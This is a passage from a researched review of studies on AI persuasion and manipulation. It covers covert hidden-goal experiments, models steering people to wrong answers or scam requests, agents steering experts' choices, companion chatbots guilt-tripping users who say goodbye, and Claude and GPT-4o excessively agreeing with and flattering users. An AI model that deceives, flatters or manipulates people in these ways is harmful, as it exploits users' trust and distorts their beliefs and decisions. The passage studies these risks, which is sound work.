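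Someone given a dozen claims has more reason to complain if four of them are false. In the contest with experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* and *Science* papers, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". For example, a model instructed to argue one side will leave out the best facts on the other.

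Nobody has established why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possibilities. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or listeners may use a mental shortcut, treating the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A model that exploited this shortcut would be manipulating people under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if every claim were true. Researchers could test for this shortcut by adding true but irrelevant facts, which should persuade only people who are responding to quantity.

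Klenk's criterion, indifference to giving people real reasons, gives a more definite answer. The reward model in the 2025 study scored replies only by how much they would change someone's mind, so a sound argument scored no higher than an equally persuasive falsehood. Persuasion selected this way seems manipulative by Klenk's test, even when the chosen reply is true. An instruction to give accurate evidence passes the test more easily, if someone checks that the model follows it.

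In the contest with experts, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, while others were far worse. The experiments therefore don't show that persuasion has to be inaccurate, and developers can reduce the false claims. One-sidedness is harder to remove because it is part of what the user asked for, and human campaigners have always been one-sided too.

The action experiments come closer to manipulation as most people understand it. Moving from small commitments to large ones and invoking future regret are old sales techniques, and a model's training text will have included both. They can be harmless when used to get people to sign a petition they already support. But they don't give anyone better reasons to sign, and a model could also use them to sell a bad investment.

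### Paid attention and fading effects

In all these experiments, researchers paid participants to talk, but voters outside an experiment can leave the conversation when they get bored. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot slipped arguments into people's everyday chats. This had only about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. There are still few measurements of effects outside the laboratory.

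Effect size may also depend on who takes part. In the same study, a single conversation about universal basic income had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on registered voters recruited by email. In a separate test on Prolific, a paid survey site, conversations on that subject had effects of 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. People who regularly answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to read a long argument and reconsider, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

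Most follow-ups have lasted only about a month. After that time, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 UK study, and about a third of the effect remained in the study by Lin and colleagues. The contest with experts has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. Among the participants who returned, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would stop the decline.

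A temporary effect is enough for some purposes. A political campaign needs it to last only until polling day, and a fraudster only until the victim sends the money.

The conversations were also entirely in writing. In speech, a model can't deliver 300 words in a second, and a person's voice, face or reputation may matter more. The experiments paired strangers, so human persuaders might do better with people who know them. The experiments also asked people only for a signature or part of a £1 bonus. Getting someone to give 21 pence more to Save the Children after ten minutes of conversation doesn't show that an AI could get them to hand over their savings.

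## Experiments in which the AI works against the person's interest

Most of the models in the experiments above argued for a political view or a charity, and participants could usually tell which side the model was on. A manipulator normally conceals what it wants, who it is, or that its advice will leave the other person worse off. Other researchers have built these kinds of concealment into experiments. They can't let anyone come to serious harm, so the losses are small or imaginary, but they can measure how often people follow an adviser that isn't on their side.

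### Hidden goals in politics, money and health

In the Google DeepMind study, the largest of these projects, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants considered a public policy. Others believed they were trying out an investment platform and divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. The rest believed they were trying out a health platform and chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

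Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first talked to a model that had only a covert goal, such as getting them to prefer the risky fund. The second talked to a model that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The third, a control group, talked to no AI and instead turned over six cards of arguments, also one-sided. Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition, staking an extra dollar on their investments or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

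The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome. "Changed sides" means someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counts. "Became firmer" means someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The last column compares each version of the model with the cards, starting with the goal-only version.

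| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83, 2.10 |
| Policy: became firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39, 1.46 |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25, 1.34 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05, 3.44 |
| Finance: became firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53, 4.76 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38, 1.52 |
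| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79, 1.42 |
| Health: became firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73, 1.04 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02, 1.16 |

An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. Among people in the finance task who began by preferring the other fund, 153 changed sides with the cards and 282 didn't. With the manipulative instructions, 327 did and 175 didn't. The odds ratio is 3.44, but the share who changed sides less than doubled, from 35 to 65 percent. Still, 30 more people in every 100 is a big effect for a short chat.

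The ratios compare a conversation with a set of cards. A model that argued openly and fairly for one fund might also be more persuasive than the cards, because it can answer questions. No participants talked to a neutral model, so the study can't separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were less likely to become firmer in their views but more likely to act. Most other research in this field took place in Western countries, so its figures may not hold elsewhere.

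### Why the model did worse than cards on health

In the health task, the model given only a goal was less persuasive than the cards. Half of those who were neutral or already agreed with it became firmer, compared with 58 percent of those who read the cards. The difference was small but statistically significant.

The cards are probably part of the explanation. In the health task, they looked like comments from earlier users, including one who was "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet. In the finance task, they summarised analysts' views. The health cards made 58 percent of readers firmer, compared with only 17 percent for the finance cards, so the model had a much higher baseline to beat in the health task.

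People in the health task also rated the goal-only version as less knowledgeable, at 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If they are right, safeguards meant to prevent bad medical advice also made the model less persuasive. But when instructed to manipulate, the model still got 55 percent of its opponents to change sides, significantly more than the cards did.

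### Whether manipulative tactics help

It is unclear whether manipulative tactics caused that last result, because the researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the accuracy of their automated judge. In those conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with at least one tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. If replies were independent, a conversation with five replies would have a 37 percent chance of containing a tactic at the lower rate and an 84 percent chance at the higher one. Yet the share of opponents who changed sides rose only from 46 to 49 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

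Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. However, the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused these differences. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they examined.

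*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) included a comparison that the Google DeepMind study lacked. Its 233 participants each talked to one of three AI agents about financial choices, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. The first agent tried to benefit the user, the second had a hidden aim of steering the user to a worse option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. The table shows how many people shifted towards the harmful option.

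| Type of choice | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

Every participant here talked to an AI, so the difference must come from the agent's aim. The tactics had no measurable added effect, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

Both studies suggest that someone who wants to manipulate people only needs to give a model a goal. They don't need to know any techniques, because the model already has its own, presumably learned from human text and refined in post-training. A safeguard that checked only for instructions mentioning guilt, fear or false urgency would therefore miss the simplest way to misuse a model.

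### Steering people to wrong answers

Giving a wrong answer in a quiz that pays for right ones is more clearly against a person's interest than choosing a risky fund, though the loss is small. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

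| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was better than paid humans at both truthful and deceptive persuasion, and its advantage was larger when it was misleading people. The 45.7 percent includes some people who would have picked the wrong answer anyway, so the share Claude fooled was smaller. But its deceptive arguments did make people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone, and its truthful ones made them more accurate.

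The researchers' analysis of the wording suggests that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction. Carroll and colleagues suspected that training on human ratings might encourage an authoritative tone. Such a tone helps when the model is right, but listeners can't tell from it when the model is wrong.

Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. This is somewhat reassuring, but Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a competent swindler would give good advice for weeks and then lie once about something expensive. Participants also knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, a warning that people don't get when they ask an ordinary assistant for advice.

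The model in this experiment dates from October 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do. The results also vary by model. When the researchers used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader in a second experiment, its persuasiveness differed from Claude's.

### A week of texting with a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim over weeks or months and then recommends a fraudulent investment. Criminal syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff spent their time finding targets and winning their trust. Managers took over when it was time to ask for money.

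Much of the trust-building followed a script. One trafficking victim described copying and pasting prepared dialogue and being trained to give the target "emotional value". According to Gressel and colleagues, a language model learns similar language of empathy and rapport from the fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges in its training text.

To test whether a model could do this job, they had 22 people text with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both were human, but one was a language model set up to text like a person. By the end, participants trusted the model significantly more than the human operator, and 46 percent complied with the model's request, compared with 18 percent for the human's. Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that the request was to download an app, and that participants sent about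 80 percent of their messages to the chatbot.

With 22 participants, those percentages mean that about ten people obeyed the model and four obeyed the human. Assuming every participant received both requests, the probability of such a gap arising by chance depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the model, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent if none of them did. The result for trust is statistically stronger, with a P value of 0.007, but it still comes from 22 people.

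The experiment also stopped well short of a real scam. Downloading an app is a plausible first step towards a fake trading platform, but it costs nothing. In the compounds, senior staff handle the stage at which the victim sends money, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could do that. According to the interviews, however, scam operations already use language models.

According to Prada, the chatbot succeeded by being persistent, remembering details and showing interest in the other person. Most people would call that being a good friend. The chatbot deceived people about its identity and purpose, but its messages could be kind and otherwise true.

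### Experts and a hidden coin flip

Professionals doing their own kind of work should be harder to steer than people who text with strangers, who may be lonely, or people who take online quizzes, who may not care much about the answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions.

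*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind that announcement, tested the assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about method and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

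In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) lists several ways to assess the farm programme. Analysts could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could adjust for differences between farms or compare how farms changed over time. They could include all the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. Each option is defensible, but the choice can change the result. For example, a programme that helps three huge farms and does nothing for 200 small ones looks good if large farms get more weight, but useless if every farm counts equally.

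For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was told to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. On the four questions of method, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected without any influence. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival.

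Taking a position first gave participants only limited protection against the agent's influence. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site, participants who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

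Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but not where they had come from. When justifying their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No participant suspected that someone had fixed the agent's preferences in advance.

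The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The coin flip for that decision moved it by 17 points, which could be chance (P = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on method predicted 82 percent of recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. If that holds up, someone could steer a report's conclusion without arguing for it. But 50 people spread over 16 combinations of leanings are too few to confirm this, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

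People can go along with the agent without being persuaded by it. An analyst given an hour to work on an imaginary cooperative may accept any defensible suggestion to save effort, but might push back if a real client's money depended on the answer. The participants knew the method but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. KIberblick also points out that people in ordinary meetings defer to whoever speaks first. Psychologists have called this anchoring since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974.

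Whether the agent manipulated the participants depends on the definition. Under the trickery account it probably didn't, because it made no false claims, although it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Under the hidden-influence account it did, because the participants didn't know about the coin flip and had no easy way to find out. The flip did no harm here, since both options were sound, but an accounting firm's agent that secretly favoured whichever method produced the largest fee would work in the same way.

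An agent can also steer people without a hidden instruction. When the researchers assigned it no preference, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Nobody intends this as manipulation, but it could lead thousands of analysts to make the same choice for reasons none of them examined.

### Automated tests

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test models in other ways. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks these methods by complexity and cost. The cheapest is a refusal benchmark, which checks whether a model agrees to influence a user in ways its developers consider unacceptable. Longer conversations with a simulated user rank next, followed by the most demanding methods, which are tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave and studies of chat logs after release.

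DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) is a well-known example of the simpler experiments. Its 660 single prompts test for habits borrowed from manipulative web design, such as flattering the user, encouraging the user to keep coming back, or quietly changing the meaning of a text the model was supposed to rephrase. Other language models judge the replies. In the original study, 14 models showed the tested habit in 48 percent of cases on average. The prompts give a model an opportunity to misbehave, so this figure, like the blackmail rates, doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

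Akbulut and colleagues mention several other tests. MACHIAVELLI measures deception and power-seeking in text-based games, and OpenDeception uses simulated conversations between AI agents. PersuSafety checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure affects their behaviour. Researchers can use such tests to compare dozens of models in an afternoon, and can run them before a model is released.

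However, simulated users may change the behavior they are used to measure. The Google DeepMind team repeated its policy conversations with simulated participants who varied in knowledge and willingness to argue. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained a manipulative tactic.

| Model's instructions | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
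| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | not tested | 1.9% |

The instructions are in the same order in both columns, so simulated users seem good enough for finding out which instructions are worse. But the rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real ones. The researchers think the simulated users behaved differently from real ones, though the researchers could also use harsher prompts when no human would read the replies, which may have raised the rates too.

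The bottom row is this study's closest measure of unprompted manipulation. The rate is low, at 1.9 percent, but may still be an overestimate. The most common tactic there was casting doubt on the person's sources, and telling someone to be careful with a newspaper report can be good advice. With a rate this low, the judge's mistakes could account for a good part of the total.

### What a transcript leaves out

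Every automated test ends with a judge reading what a model wrote. The judge can tell whether the model attempted a guilt trip, but not whether anyone felt guilty or changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation takes two parties, so a test with only one can't measure whether it succeeds. A line such as "your children will suffer for this" might persuade one parent and annoy another so much that she ends the conversation, but the transcripts would be identical up to that point.

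Simulated users don't solve this problem, because their changes of mind are also text generated by a language model. Researchers can calibrate simulated users against real people, but only after running the experiment with people. The differences between policy, finance and health also show that a calibration for one topic may fail for another.

Transcripts can also look innocent when the influence is strong. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. Each friendly message is harmless on its own, and the harm depends on a purpose that doesn't appear in the messages. The transcripts from the experts' study would also show an agent giving sensible statistical advice. The researchers could detect its influence only because they had flipped the coins themselves and could compare people whose agents leaned different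 ways.

Asking people afterwards isn't a reliable way to find out whether an AI influenced them. Most of the analysts never mentioned the agent, and only a comparison between randomly assigned groups showed how far they had followed it. Outside an experiment there is usually no such comparison, so an investigator could miss the influence even with a complete chat log and a cooperative witness.

Transcripts are still useful despite these limits. Someone who tries to deceive a friend and fails has still wronged the friend, and Akbulut and colleagues treat the attempt itself as a harm. A developer also has to judge a model before release, when only its behaviour can be observed.

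### What research ethics rules out

Researchers can't directly test the most serious kinds of AI manipulation. No review board would approve a trial in which a model tries to take half the participants' savings, blackmails them, isolates them from their families or talks them out of medical treatment, so experimenters use substitutes. In the Google DeepMind study, the funds, supplements and charities were fictional, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. They later watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it.

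The researchers also couldn't be as manipulative as a criminal would be. They used their harshest prompts only on simulated participants. They didn't study highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship and romance, and they list both as future work. Manipulation would probably do the most damage in those situations. The scam experiment came closest to them, since its participants spent a week getting close to a partner who wasn't what they thought and were then asked to install an app.

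Informed consent also makes these experiments difficult, because researchers normally tell people what they are agreeing to, and people who expect manipulation guard against it. Liu and colleagues warned their quiz takers that the advice might be unhelpful, which probably reduced the effect they were trying to measure. The researchers in the scam study let participants believe that both partners were human, which made the test more realistic but required a more serious deception.

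Some of these restrictions may make the experiments exaggerate how easily people give in. People may be less careful with an imaginary $1,000 than with a real one, and they may trust a chatbot in a university or company study more than they would trust a stranger online. The Google DeepMind participants also couldn't leave the browser window to find out whether the charity existed. Other restrictions may make the experiments understate the risk, because a real manipulator can choose the most vulnerable targets, spend months on them and drop the ones who resist.

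## Evidence from everyday use

Studies of everyday use can cover situations that experiments leave out, such as real crises, long attachments and companies that earn more from longer conversations. They can do this because people at home use chatbots without being paid to, and no ethics board reviews what the chatbots write to them. Most of these studies have no control group, which makes it harder to tell what effect the chatbot had.

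### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. Many make money from adverts, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer, and they can intervene when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in about 12 to 23 percent of real conversations with three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations.

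Researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular chatbot apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, the chatbots tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37.4 percent of their replies, for example by causing guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz, with 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 31 percent on Replika. The chatbot on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, did this in none of its 200 replies.

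Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may beg the user to stay because that is his role.

De Freitas and colleagues do not determine why the chatbots do this. A developer may have told them to, or training may have rewarded long sessions. The models may also be imitating clingy people in their training text. The replies from Flourish show that a companion app does not have to use these tactics.

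The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's reply, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
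| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure is that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to 14 times, but the baseline is very low because most people who got a polite goodbye left. Even the most effective farewell kept people for less than two minutes on average. Many of those who wrote back were still trying to leave. In a sample of 250 such conversations, about three quarters of participants repeated that they were going, and 43 percent were polite about it.

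The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The arm-grabbing and needy replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that kept whichever reply held users longest without driving them away would probably end up using the hint.

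### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement with the model's, or let it make personal decisions for them. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely tell from a conversation what the user went on to believe or do.

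A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with a severe risk. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases for all three risks was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

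Most of the risk of false beliefs came from excessive agreement. In some severe cases, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and the model treated coincidences at work or technical glitches as proof. Users then returned with larger suspicions, and the model confirmed those too. Unlike a swindler's victims, the users usually supplied the false beliefs themselves, so "manipulation" is an awkward word for this. Klenk's test might still apply, since confirming whatever a user suspects takes little account of reasons.

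In another pattern, the person at risk of manipulation was outside the conversation. Users asked what to write to a romantic interest, sometimes through more than 50 exchanges. The model gave them exact wording, told them how many hours to wait, and supplied what the researchers' summary calls "psychological manipulation tactics". The recipient may not have known that a model wrote the messages. Some users who sent such messages regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

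The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message has no need to tell the chatbot. Mistakes by the model that rated the conversations could make the figures too high or too low. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figures are probably accurate enough to show that severe cases are rare, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.05 percent from one of 0.08 percent.

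The first step of the analysis also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. For example, a conversation in which a scammer asked Claude to write a letter to a widow would not appear in the results. The results therefore provide little evidence about manipulation that users request in order to commit fraud, and they cover only one company's chatbot.

### When users reward the wrong replies

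Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice and showed signs of regret. This makes sense, because people can object only to harm they notice, and someone with a false belief doesn't know it is false.

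These ratings could teach a model bad habits if developers used them as a reward. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude draft up to 32 answers to each, and picked the answer the reward model scored highest. Selecting answers this way hardly changed the share that were disempowering. Under the formula given earlier, a reward that scores two replies equally doesn't change their relative probabilities, so it would neither create such a habit nor remove one.

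In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

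This is the clearest public case of reward-driven flattery in a major product, and it resembles what Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account of the ratings' role is its own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled test. Flattery also isn't always manipulation, and the episode doesn't show how many users changed a belief or decision because of it.

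### What a log can't show

Researchers can learn from chat logs roughly how often a behaviour occurs and in which kinds of conversation, but not how the user would have fared without the chatbot. A woman who asks a chatbot every night whether her neighbours are spying on her may have grown more frightened because it agreed with her, or she may have turned to it because her fear was already growing.

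Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June, shortly after new Claude models came out. But people may also have become more comfortable confiding in a chatbot. Or users may have had less reason to rate conversations about code as models made fewer ordinary mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute argues for randomised trials because they let researchers change one feature of a model and measure its effect on people.

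### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the institute that comes close to everyday use but still has a comparison group. The 2,028 participants, all UK adults, talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to a model's internal activity to make it act as if it sought a relationship with the user. Its replies then included jokes, confidences, and claims to have feelings and experiences. By adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector, the researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned one to each participant.

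In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from people growing to like the cold versions, and the rest came from people tiring of the warm ones. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

The researchers also asked each week how sad participants felt when conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. Sadness rose slightly faster with warmer versions, but this difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.045).

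People therefore came to enjoy the warm versions less while one sign of attachment grew. Another sign, feeling understood by the chatbot, declined over the weeks, and it also declined faster with warmer versions. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

Moderately warm versions of the Llama model were the most appealing and created the strongest attachment, while the warmest put some people off. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, the median of the 2025 models they tested was equivalent to 0.28, so commercial chatbots were typically already warmer than the unmodified Llama.

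The trial didn't test whether anyone used the attachment to change a participant's beliefs or spending. But the warmth consisted partly of false claims to lived experience, which would count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition. The results also suggest that developers should be wary of ratings of a single conversation, which are typical in training. These ratings overestimate how appealing people will find a warm chatbot after a month, and they can't show whether people will find it hard to leave.

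### Looking for persuasion in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that AI persuasion affected the US midterm elections of November 2026, although we might expect political effects if models can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily, and the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging would have made Republicans do better than their polls. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also failed to reach much of an audience, at least in OpenAI's first report on them.

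The adverts are a poor test of the laboratory findings, because the experiments found the largest effects in conversation, and adverts are one-way. Election results also have no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. The midterms are good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a small one, because an effect of half a point could decide a close race and still not show up in polls that were wrong by four points.

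Tadepalli's evidence on conversations is more informative. A few campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. One reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and that between 10 and 20 percent of those kept texting for an hour or more. If a campaign contacted 100,000 voters, that would mean 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. In the experiments, researchers paid people to take part.

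Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon accepts that models are persuasive, but expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its aims are good or bad.

### The price of a changed mind

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on college fees for illegal immigrants. A chatbot and a video each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get people's attention and achieve the same effect outside the experiment.

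The estimate for the video assumes that real viewers are much less attentive, so an online advert would have only 1 percent of the effect measured in the experiment. It would then persuade 1 viewer in 2,000. At $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view, persuading one person would cost $100.

Adverts on Meta's platforms invited people to talk to the chatbot, at a cost of $3.68 per conversation. If 1 conversation in 20 changes someone's mind, as in the experiment, that is $74 per person persuaded. Paying people a dollar to talk lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48. Simon quotes the published range as $48 to $75.

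These figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper, because the two calculations treat the experimental results differently. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain in the real world, and used the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14 percent, an advert would cost only about $7 per changed mind. They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all, although the people who came through Meta's adverts seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants. On the other hand, the experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have been more persuasive than a campaign video.

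Chatbot campaigns are also hard to expand. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so even a conversation with each of them would change only about 5,500 minds. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people use them.

### A secret test on Reddit

Covert persuasion might be more common than it looks, because a successful fake account will seem like an ordinary person. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has ever changed their mind because of a post from a no-name account, but people who have might not know that a model wrote the post.

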